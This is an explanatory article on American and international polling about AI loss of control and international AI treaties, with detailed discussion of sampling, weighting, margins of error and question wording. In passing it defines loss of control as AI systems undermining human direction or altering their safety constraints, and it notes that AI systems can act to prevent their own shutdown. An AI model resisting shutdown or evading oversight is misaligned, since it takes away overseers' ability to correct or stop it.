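# Public opinion on losing control of AI and on international AI treaties, and how poll questions shape the answers

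## How an AI opinion poll is made and what its terms mean

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a few hundred or a few thousand people and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. Polls on artificial intelligence are fairly new. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023, and more than half of those surveys dated from the last two years. In 2025 and 2026 many American polls asked whether humans could lose control of AI and whether countries should agree to limit it. Most found majorities who worry about losing control and favour an agreement. The majorities vary a lot in size, and much of the variation comes from how pollsters ask the questions.

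### Loss of control, superintelligence, international agreement

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, though specialists have not settled on one definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Its definition covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. If a company could not control a model for a week but then recovered it, that would probably count as loss of control under the European definition but not the Singapore one.

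Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control, found no consensus, and proposed a scale. It runs from "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain) through "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great effort) to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. A US Senate bill they quote would count it as loss of control even if a system altered its safety constraints without authorization.

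In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American research and polling organisation, asked voters whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. The question did not define losing control, so two people who both agreed may have had very different events in mind, from a program ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity.

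Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Polls define it in different words or avoid the term. AIPI's questionnaire uses the phrase "AI systems smarter than humans", which some respondents will take to describe systems that already exist. Losing control of AI doesn't have to involve superintelligence. Some of the definitions of it that Stix and colleagues collected assume superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

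An international agreement is any commitment between states on AI. In the loosest kind, governments coordinate their safety standards without penalties for falling short. The strictest kind is a treaty, which is legally binding and could ban some kinds of AI development. AIPI asked about "working with other countries on shared safety standards" and likened these standards to agreements on nuclear technology. The wording is still close to the loosest kind of agreement, so a person's support for it doesn't show whether they would support a treaty.

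### Who gets asked

A pollster first has to choose a population. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. AIPI polled 1,007 likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote in the next election. Other polls sample registered voters, a group that falls between these two. The choice matters for AI because older Americans vote more. In AIPI's poll, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. A sample of likely voters should therefore be somewhat more worried than a sample of all adults, even if nobody's views have changed.

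Next the pollster finds these people, usually through a panel, which is a standing pool of people who take surveys. The organisers of a probability panel recruit at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so nobody can volunteer. AP-NORC used a probability panel. People sign up for an opt-in panel, often through an online advertisement, and get a small reward for each survey. Opt-in panels are cheaper and far more common. Only 18% of the AI surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information used probability samples. AIPI recruited from opt-in panels through the company Cint's marketplace. The pollster Gary Langer complains in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) that such marketplaces list hundreds of panels and that he could find no details on how they were built or are managed.

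The rewards attract people who click through surveys without reading them. Mercer (2026) measured this problem for the Pew Research Center in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, using 11,114 opt-in respondents also recruited through Cint. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% gave an impossible answer to at least one of four trap questions. Another measure was acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In an extreme form of this, 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In an earlier Pew comparison, the share who did so was 8% in opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% in probability panels.

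Bogus respondents probably do little to distort the big majorities in AI polls. Suppose 7% of a sample agree with everything. A statement that 85% of the honest respondents accept will then score 86%, only one point too high, but a statement that 5% of them accept will score 12%, more than double the true figure. The best-known failure of opt-in polling fits this pattern. According to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 20% of respondents under 30 in one such poll called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did when Pew repeated the question with a probability sample. The small percentages in an opt-in AI poll therefore deserve the most suspicion. Figures for young people, including AIPI's 41%, also deserve some, because bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, according to Pew Research Center.

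Screening helps reduce the share of respondents who say yes indiscriminately, which fell to 1% after Mercer removed everyone who fell for a trap question. AIPI gave less weight to respondents who failed its attention checks, but it did not publish the checks with its results. Mercer warns that many common checks miss bogus respondents and confuse honest ones.

### Weighting, wording and the headline

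No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of its members counts double. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It asked only those who said they had voted in 2024 whom they had voted for, and 823 of the 1,007 respondents (82%) answered. In the weighted results, 95% had voted. If 823 is a raw count, as it seems to be, a respondent who had not voted in 2024 counted for only about a quarter as much as one who had.

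Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures. People who take online surveys in their spare time may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics. Weighting by those three traits would not correct for this difference, which could skew the results of a poll about AI.

An agree/disagree question presents one statement and asks whether the respondent agrees with it. A forced choice asks the respondent to pick between two or more stated positions. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is presented, is a concern mainly with agree/disagree questions, because a forced choice has no single statement to agree with. It affects honest respondents who are tired or polite as well as bogus ones.

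Both formats can also produce non-attitudes, which are answers given on the spot by people who had no opinion before they were asked. The polling company Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its surveys. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this person. Dreksler and colleagues also describe an influential view in political science that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations are on their minds. If that is right, the wording of a question partly creates the opinion it measures, because it brings some considerations to mind. A "don't know" option lets people say they have no opinion, but only 11% of the AI questions in the database had one. AIPI's questions did offer "not sure".

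A pollster can test the effect of a question's wording with a split-sample experiment, in which randomly chosen halves of the sample get different versions of the question. Any difference in the answers beyond chance then comes from the wording. Comparing two separate polls gives much weaker evidence, because they usually also differ in date, panel and population.

The pollster publishes the overall percentages for each question, ideally with the exact wording, in a document called the topline. A press release or report then turns some of these into headlines, which can change the meaning slightly. One statement in the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) topline reads: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Among likely voters, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. On the cover of AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), this became "86% want a guaranteed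 off switch". Agreeing with a statement someone else wrote is a weaker commitment than wanting something. AIPI also notes that most of its policy questions were forced choices between a policy and the strongest objection to it, but the off switch was an agree/disagree item with no objection.

### What a margin of error covers

Even a perfectly honest random sample will differ from the population by chance, and the margin of error says by how much. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is

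margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if the pollster drew new samples over and over, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Pollsters quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With AIPI's 1,007 respondents it comes to ±3.1 points.

AIPI states a margin of ±4.2 rather than ±3.1, probably because of weighting. When some respondents count for much more than others, the result depends more on fewer people, so chance affects it more. Guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, describes a common correction, which is to multiply the margin by √(1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean weight)²) (AAPOR (2016)). AIPI does not say how it calculated its figure, but 4.2 is about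 1.36 times 3.1. A simple random sample of roughly 540 people, a little over half as many as AIPI polled, would have the same ±4.2 margin.

This also happens outside opt-in panels. AP-NORC's sample of 2,140 adults would have a margin of ±2.1 points if it were a simple random sample. The stated margin is ±2.9, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 1,140, so the proportional loss is nearly the same.

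Comparisons between groups are shakier than the overall figures, because each group is smaller and each brings its own error. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats agreed and 83% of Republicans. The poll had about 339 Republicans, and judging by the weighted shares about 350 Democrats. For the difference between two groups the formula becomes

margin = 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 350 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 339)

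or about 5.3 points, which already exceeds the five-point gap. Applying the same factor of 1.36 for weighting (a rough step, since the weights may vary less within a party than across the sample) raises it to about 7. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 12 points, with Democrats keener, to 2 points the other way. AI Policy Institute heads its chapter on party "Partisan differences are negligible". The poll is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with a gap of ten points, which few people would call negligible. What chance cannot explain away is the level of agreement, which is very high in both parties.

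All of this assumes that AIPI's respondents were drawn at random, but they were not. For an opt-in panel, the margin describes the likely error only if the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased, meaning that weighting has removed every difference between panel members and everybody else that bears on the answers. Otherwise, the poll has a further error that interviewing more people won't reduce. Langer quotes older AAPOR language calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". AAPOR's current rules are milder. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows pollsters to report one if they describe the underlying model in detail and explain how they validated its assumptions.

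AIPI's evidence on this point is that the polling company YouGov put a set of AIPI's questions to its own sample in 2023 and got similar results. This is reassuring about AIPI's particular suppliers, but less so about opt-in polling in general, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in and the two could share the same bias.

Probability panels depend on assumptions too, because many people they invite never respond. AAPOR (2013) concluded that inference from any survey relies on some modelling. But the assumptions behind probability panels hold up better in practice than those behind opt-in panels. *The Accuracy of Measurements* checked American surveys against 40 benchmark variables and found probability samples the most accurate, opt-in panels the least, and mixtures of the two in between. No plausible panel bias would reverse a result like 86% to 6%, but if a poll finds 52% support, the type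 of panel could determine whether it shows a majority.

### Who pays for the poll

News organisations commission polls to report on, and universities run them for research. Advocacy groups commission them for evidence that the public shares their concerns. Firms aligned with a party poll for campaigns and publish some of the results. AI companies and their trade associations also commission polls. Some pollsters fit more than one of these categories. AP-NORC belongs to a news agency and a university's research organisation. AIPI describes its work as independent research, writes its own questionnaires and addresses the results to policymakers.

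A sponsor with a stake in the result can influence a poll by choosing the questions and by deciding which answers to publish. Most research on funding bias comes from medicine, where, as Dreksler and colleagues note, industry funding is associated with pro-industry conclusions and with negative studies going unpublished. Polling is probably vulnerable too. Sponsorship is a reason to check the wording, but it doesn't prove bias, because an interested sponsor can still ask fair questions. Newspaper polls can also be clumsily worded.

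The AAPOR code makes such reading possible when pollsters follow it. It requires them to disclose who sponsored and who conducted the poll, the exact wording of the questions and any preceding text likely to influence the answers, how they recruited the sample, and how they weighted it. It also bars them from using the word "poll" for answers generated by AI. Selective publication is harder to detect because readers can't examine a questionnaire that was never published.

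## Do people expect humans to lose control of AI?

Most Americans think AI could escape human control, and most worry about where it is heading, but it is much less clear how many expect a catastrophe. In the polls of 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents giving the alarmed answer ranged from 16% to about 80%, probably in large part because pollsters asked different questions. Some asked whether a disaster is possible, while others asked how big the risk is, how much it worries people, whether it will happen, or whether the government should prevent it. A person can give the alarmed answer to some of these questions and not to others without contradicting themselves.

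### Whether it could happen

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. People can truthfully say this "could" happen whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or think it's nearly certain.

Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults from a probability panel several questions about AI between 13 and 18 August 2025, with a margin of error of ±1.5 points. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences "that people will ultimately not be able to control". Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reports that 58% in the same poll feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" (20% disagreed) and 47% thought AI was bad for humanity (31% did not). All three figures come from one sample, so differences between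 samples can't explain the 20-point gap between 67% and 47%.

The most popular of the three statements, which 67% agreed with, is also the vaguest. Cars and social media had consequences that nobody managed to control, even though people could still switch off a car. Someone could therefore agree with the statement without ever having imagined a system that humans cannot correct or shut down.

The news organisation Politico and the London research firm Public First instead asked about degrees of risk, in an online survey of 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, the figure that was widely reported. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* correctly described it as the share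 who see at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stated less precisely, under its headline, that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", when only 26% had picked that answer.

Adding the three answers together is legitimate, but the total depends heavily on which answers are included, and it falls to 37% without the "moderate" ones. The labels also have no percentages attached, so one respondent may use "moderate" for a 2% chance and another for 40%. Even a 2% chance of the end of humanity is arguably an enormous risk, and someone who chose "moderate" for that reason would still expect humanity to survive.

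### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The headline figure of 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

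Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A respondent who gives human extinction a 1% chance might reasonably be very concerned, so the 73% can't be read as a forecast.

YouGov gets a lower result with a similar question. In June 2025, it asked adult citizens how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very (16%) or somewhat (27%) concerned, 30 points below Quinnipiac's figure. The wording is a more plausible explanation for the gap than the fifteen months between the polls, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". Time doesn't explain the whole gap, since 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.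 The overall figure could reach 73% only if everyone else were far more worried than liberals. The two pollsters also recruit differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

People can worry about AI and still think other dangers are worse. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence", about the same as volcanoes and tsunamis. The figure for AI is low partly because people could choose only three causes. Still, it suggests that many of the 43% whom YouGov had found concerned two months earlier thought other causes were more likely.

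People who know more about AI seem to worry more about it, though the evidence is thin. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, as MarketingProfs reported. People who claim expertise in an online survey don't always have it. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette tested knowledge directly in a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People with high scores were more likely than others to consider the risks a good reason not to develop very advanced AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. Fewer knew that AI systems can act to prevent their own shutdown, the behaviour most directly relevant to losing control.

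### Whether they think it will happen

Yahoo and YouGov came closest to asking for a forecast. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, they asked 1,770 adults how likely several statements about the future were to come true. Sixty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI's intellect would advance to the point where "humans won't be able to control it anymore", and 53% said the same of "AI will destroy humanity". Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reproduces the wording of the statements.

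Those figures may not mean that most Americans expect to lose control of AI, because many respondents also agreed with a prediction that seems to conflict with that one. In the same sample, 61% thought it likely that AI will continue to improve yet "never surpass human intelligence". Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely. It is just about possible to hold both views, since a computer virus can escape control without being clever, and "somewhat likely" may mean "a real chance" rather than "more likely than not". But 64% also thought AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 60% that it would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. Majorities called all five of these futures likely, which looks a lot like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

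An earlier YouGov poll shows the same problem. In March 2025, YouGov asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and 60% said that it already was (13%) or that this was very likely (25%) or somewhat likely (22%). Within eight months, then, YouGov found both a majority who thought AI would overtake human intelligence and a majority who thought it never would. Opinion could have changed in between, but it probably did not reverse.

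The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure for AI destroying humanity. Some respondents may consider humanity "destroyed" if civilisation collapses but some people survive, and the two samples also differ. Even so, a result that halves when a different pollster asks a similar question is not a solid measure of what people expect.

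Bryson Gillette asked directly about control in late September 2026, but its question had a condition attached. The firm told 1,000 registered voters that superintelligent AI means AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. As Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports, 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system if companies built it. This isn't the share who expect humans to lose control. Leaving aside the risk from less capable systems, the chance that a person should give to that is

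P(loss of control) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(loss of control if it is built)

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of ever existing, and that humans would have an 80% chance of losing control of it if it did. This person belongs with the 61%, but thinks humans will probably never lose control of a superintelligence, since the combined chance is only 24%. Bryson Gillette's figure is a better measure of whether people trust anyone to manage such a system than of what they think is coming. "Little or no control" also groups people who think humans would keep some influence with people who think they would keep none.

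The firm's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute has the same limitation. Half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". Someone who trusts companies to put safeguards in place could give that answer without being especially worried.

### Wanting to keep control

Support is highest when pollsters ask what ought to happen. In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The poll's strength is that it used a probability panel, but the answers don't show whether people expect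 humans to lose control. Somebody who thinks the danger is remote can still want the government to guard against it, as people want safe nuclear plants without expecting a meltdown. Even a person who is sure that humans will lose control might call the goal unimportant, because they think the government can't achieve it.

Respondents also didn't have to choose between goals, so they could put control at or near the top of the list without giving up anything else. They were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers. Most considered environmental protection and economic growth highly important too, about half said this of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, described above, voters likewise wanted to impose a condition on companies, that they build the most powerful AI only if humans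 can shut it down and keep control of it.

"Human control" can also mean that people, rather than AI, decide things like who gets a loan. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports results from Rutgers University's regular survey of American attitudes to AI. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. Some of AP-NORC's eight in ten may well have been thinking of decisions like these and not of a system that resists being switched off.

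Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, and he could easily picture self-driving trucks on the interstate. On the subject of AI turning on people, he brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I don't know where it's going to land."

### AI acting alone, or people misusing it

AI could also threaten humanity while under human control. For example, a terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a disease. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

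The 73% in the same poll includes people who mainly fear terrorists or hostile governments, because the question about human survival left open how AI would threaten it. At most 33 of the 73 points can come from people who worry more about autonomous agents than about human misuse. The same caution applies to Politico's 63% and to YouGov's question about the end of the human race, since neither specifies a cause. The share of Americans who fear autonomous AI may still be larger than a third, because respondents had to pick the greater worry, and many of the 52% who chose human misuse may be nearly as worried about autonomous agents.

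CBS News and YouGov avoided this difficulty by asking about the two dangers separately when they polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. The order is the same as in Quinnipiac's poll, but here a majority fears each danger. CBS then gave its video about the poll a stronger headline, according to which most Americans "think AI will harm humans", which is a prediction rather than a worry.

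Loss of control also came second in voter research published in 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, voters leaned towards the economy. Across these comparisons, Americans take the idea of AI acting on its own seriously but tend to rank it below dangers they already know, such as criminals and unemployment.

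### Whether worry is growing

Most of a rise like the one from 43% concerned in 2025 to 73% in 2026 could come from changing the question, as the comparison between YouGov and Quinnipiac showed. Only a series of polls that repeats the same wording can show a trend. Our World in Data, a research site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over time is rare.

Four American poll series are long enough to be useful. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov first asked its question about the end of the human race in April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 adults, and repeated it in 2024. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks much the same about people's day-to-day lives.

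| Series | Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% | 39%, then 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |
| Gallup | More harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | 44% | 55%, then 53% |

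The only big change in Pew's results came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. The share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, mostly because fewer people said they felt both equally. That share has hardly changed since, although AI has improved enormously. Pew's 2021 figure of 37% doesn't belong in the series because that question began with a description of AI. A steady share can also hide a change in how strongly people feel, since someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now would have given the same answer both times.

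The YouGov and Gallup figures fell and then recovered. YouGov's drop from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance, but the rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 could more easily be. If both polls had a margin of error of about ±4 points, as YouGov states for the second, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the 6-point rise only just exceeds. By June 2025, concern was roughly back to its starting level.

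Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described Quinnipiac's 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 as Americans "increasingly turning against" AI. The rise is real, but part of it may be a recovery from the dip, because Quinnipiac's series starts close to the low point of the other two. Had Quinnipiac asked in 2023, it might have found a figure well above 44%. More people were using AI by the second Quinnipiac poll, so familiarity evidently didn't reassure everyone. The share who volunteered that they had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).

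In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Politico, CBS, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Bryson Gillette all released or conducted their autumn polls within a few weeks of this, so much of the evidence on loss of control comes from an unusual month. General opinion of AI still seems to have held steady. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September.

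In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals worried about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates' views didn't change, the rise among liberals would add about five points to the national figure, bringing it to around 50%. That would be a new high for the series by a small margin.

None of these series includes a question about losing control. The closest is the Reuters/Ipsos result of 62% in October 2026, compared with the 58% who feared for the future of humankind in August 2025. The first figure covers voters and the second all adults, and it isn't clear how that affects the comparison. The AI Policy Institute found that older people, who vote more, were more concerned about AI, but in AP-NORC's poll people under 30 expressed more concern about its speed than those over 60. The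 four-point difference is therefore weak evidence that concern rose. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten civilisation. The wording was different, so that result isn't strictly part of a trend, but it shows that majorities of this size are not new.

Other repeated questions don't show a steep rise either. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. In June and July, 39% did. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the share of voters who feel worried about AI has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Worry about jobs has grown more clearly. Pew found that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in August 2024, and 71% did in June 2026. Early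 in 2026, YouGov reported that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but the table omits this figure because the question covered any technology, including nuclear weapons.

### Other countries

The broadest recent international survey to cover the subject is about military AI. Ipsos conducted it in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), questioning 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether increasing AI decision-making risks "loss of control over people's lives" and whether unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

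Agreeing with either item is not the same as predicting that humans will lose control of AI. Losing control over one's life could mean that an algorithm decides who gets a mortgage, and the existential item is only about what "could" happen if development goes unchecked. Jungherr and colleagues combine the two with items on unemployment and voter manipulation into a single score for perceived risk, so someone who mainly worries about work may still score high.

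Jungherr and colleagues expected people who perceived more risk from AI to be more hesitant about its military use, but found that they supported it more. They suggest that some respondents see AI as dangerous and conclude that their own country needs it. Acquiescence could also contribute, since people who tend to give high ratings would score high on both risk and support. If the first explanation is right, people who fear AI don't necessarily want to restrain it, and in a country that feels threatened, fear may make them want less restraint.

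The nine publics agree more about human control itself. The researchers described six military uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell as the uses became more automated, and the fully autonomous lethal system was the least acceptable in every country, including China and Britain. These answers show who people think should decide to kill but, like AP-NORC's eight in ten, not whether they expect humans to stay in charge.

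## Support for international agreements and treaties on AI

Americans usually say yes when pollsters ask whether the United States should join other countries in limiting AI. In 2026, 55% of likely voters backed shared safety standards, a fairly loose commitment. In 2024, 81% of registered voters backed a treaty, with inspections, against weapons that fire without a human decision. The more demanding commitment was more popular, but the pollsters asked about different dangers in different formats.

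Several groups, including ControlAI, campaign for a binding treaty to halt or ban superintelligence. ControlAI's founder makes the case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Polls about such a treaty seem to be rare, so support for it has to be inferred mostly from questions about milder proposals.

### Shared standards and cooperation

When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards in June 2026, 55% of respondents were in favour, 26% were opposed and 19% were not sure. Respondents first read an argument on each side. They were told that supporters say cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control don't stop at borders, and that coordinating with allies would keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. They were also told that opponents say agreements could constrain American AI development and give foreign governments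 influence over US companies, while China carries on without restrictions.

Domestic policies got more support in the same format. Government safety testing of AI models got 59%, a formal safety review 65% and cybersecurity requirements for AI companies 70%. The international element probably lowered support somewhat, although each policy was also presented with a different objection.

Independents were the most favourable group, with 60% supporting shared standards and 16% opposing them. Democrats supported them by 55% to 28%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. The poll can't show whether most Republicans are in favour, because the margin of error for that group is roughly ±7 points.

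Among people who took a side in the AIPI poll, support was 68% (55 / (55 + 26)), which is close to the results of some polls about treaties. Support might not be 68% if AIPI removed the "not sure" option, since the undecided might split differently.

Cooperation was more popular in a September 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters that YouGov conducted for the communications group ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. According to the Chinese-language news report *民意反差* (余, 2026), 79% thought working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served US national security. When asked to choose between cooperating with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as soon as possible, 85% chose cooperation.

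The first of these questions covers three dangers at once, so someone who worries only about nuclear war could say yes. The second mentions lost speed as a drawback, but not foreign influence over American companies or the possibility that China would ignore the rules, both of which AIPI's respondents had just read about. These differences are a more likely explanation for the gap than a change of opinion over the summer.

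### Treaties and inspectors

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy think tank, asked about an AI treaty in September 2023. Its *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* reports that 70% of 3,242 adults wanted the United States to participate in a treaty limiting the development of AI and its military uses, including 78% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Ipsos conducted the survey using a probability panel.

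It isn't clear what kind of treaty those respondents had in mind. It could limit AI development in general or only for military purposes, and the Council in one place describes it as an agreement about military applications. Someone who wants to keep AI out of weapons might not want to stop companies from building more capable chatbots.

The 70% also looks less remarkable beside support for the other agreements in the survey, which was 74% for participation in the International Criminal Court, 68% for the Paris climate agreement, 66% for a Pacific trade pact and 63% for the nuclear deal with Iran. Since only 14% named AI as their top concern among possible threats to humanity, many respondents were probably expressing general goodwill towards treaties. Such goodwill can fade quickly, as it did when Republican support for the Paris agreement fell from 56% in 2016 to 36% in 2017.

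The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about a treaty in much more detail. In its February 2024 survey, 3,610 registered voters from opt-in panels read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answered (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Under the proposed treaty, member countries would agree on rules for large-scale AI programs. Human operators would always have to be able to shut the programs down, and developers would have to protect them from hacking and misuse. An international agency would inspect national projects and help fix any problems. Members would have to disclose information and accept inspections, and non-members would be pressed to do the same.

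77% wanted the United States to work with other countries to create this treaty, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. This is the best evidence from these polls that Americans would accept international rules against loss of control, because the treaty includes a shutdown requirement and inspectors to check compliance.

The result is weaker evidence of support for a halt, because large-scale AI development would continue under this treaty and the description mentions no penalty for breaking the rules. Kull and colleagues write in their summary that the agency would have "intrusive powers", but that phrase was not in the treaty description that respondents read. Respondents also said only that the United States should work to create a treaty, and someone who supports negotiations could still oppose the treaty they produce.

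The figure is also old, and the program's published 2025 results don't include this treaty. Campaigners still seem to cite it. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition for a treaty between the United States and China, writes that 77% of voters support a "strong international AI treaty". He gives no source, but the number matches the Maryland result.

In the same 2024 survey, 81% favoured working towards a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose to fire on a target without a human decision. The treaty would require members to let a United Nations agency inspect their weapons systems. Support was 74% when the program repeated the question in the summer of 2025, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing,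 including the argument that it could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing.

The seven-point fall is too big to be chance alone, because the margin of error for the difference is about √(3.0² + 1.8²), or 3.5 points. But it may not be a real change of opinion, because the two surveys sampled different groups. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the first survey covered registered voters, while the second covered 1,202 adults and used a different panel. Support in 2025 was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats, both above the overall figure, so support must have been lower among people outside the two parties. Adults who aren't registered to vote are less likely to have a party, so including them could have lowered the total.

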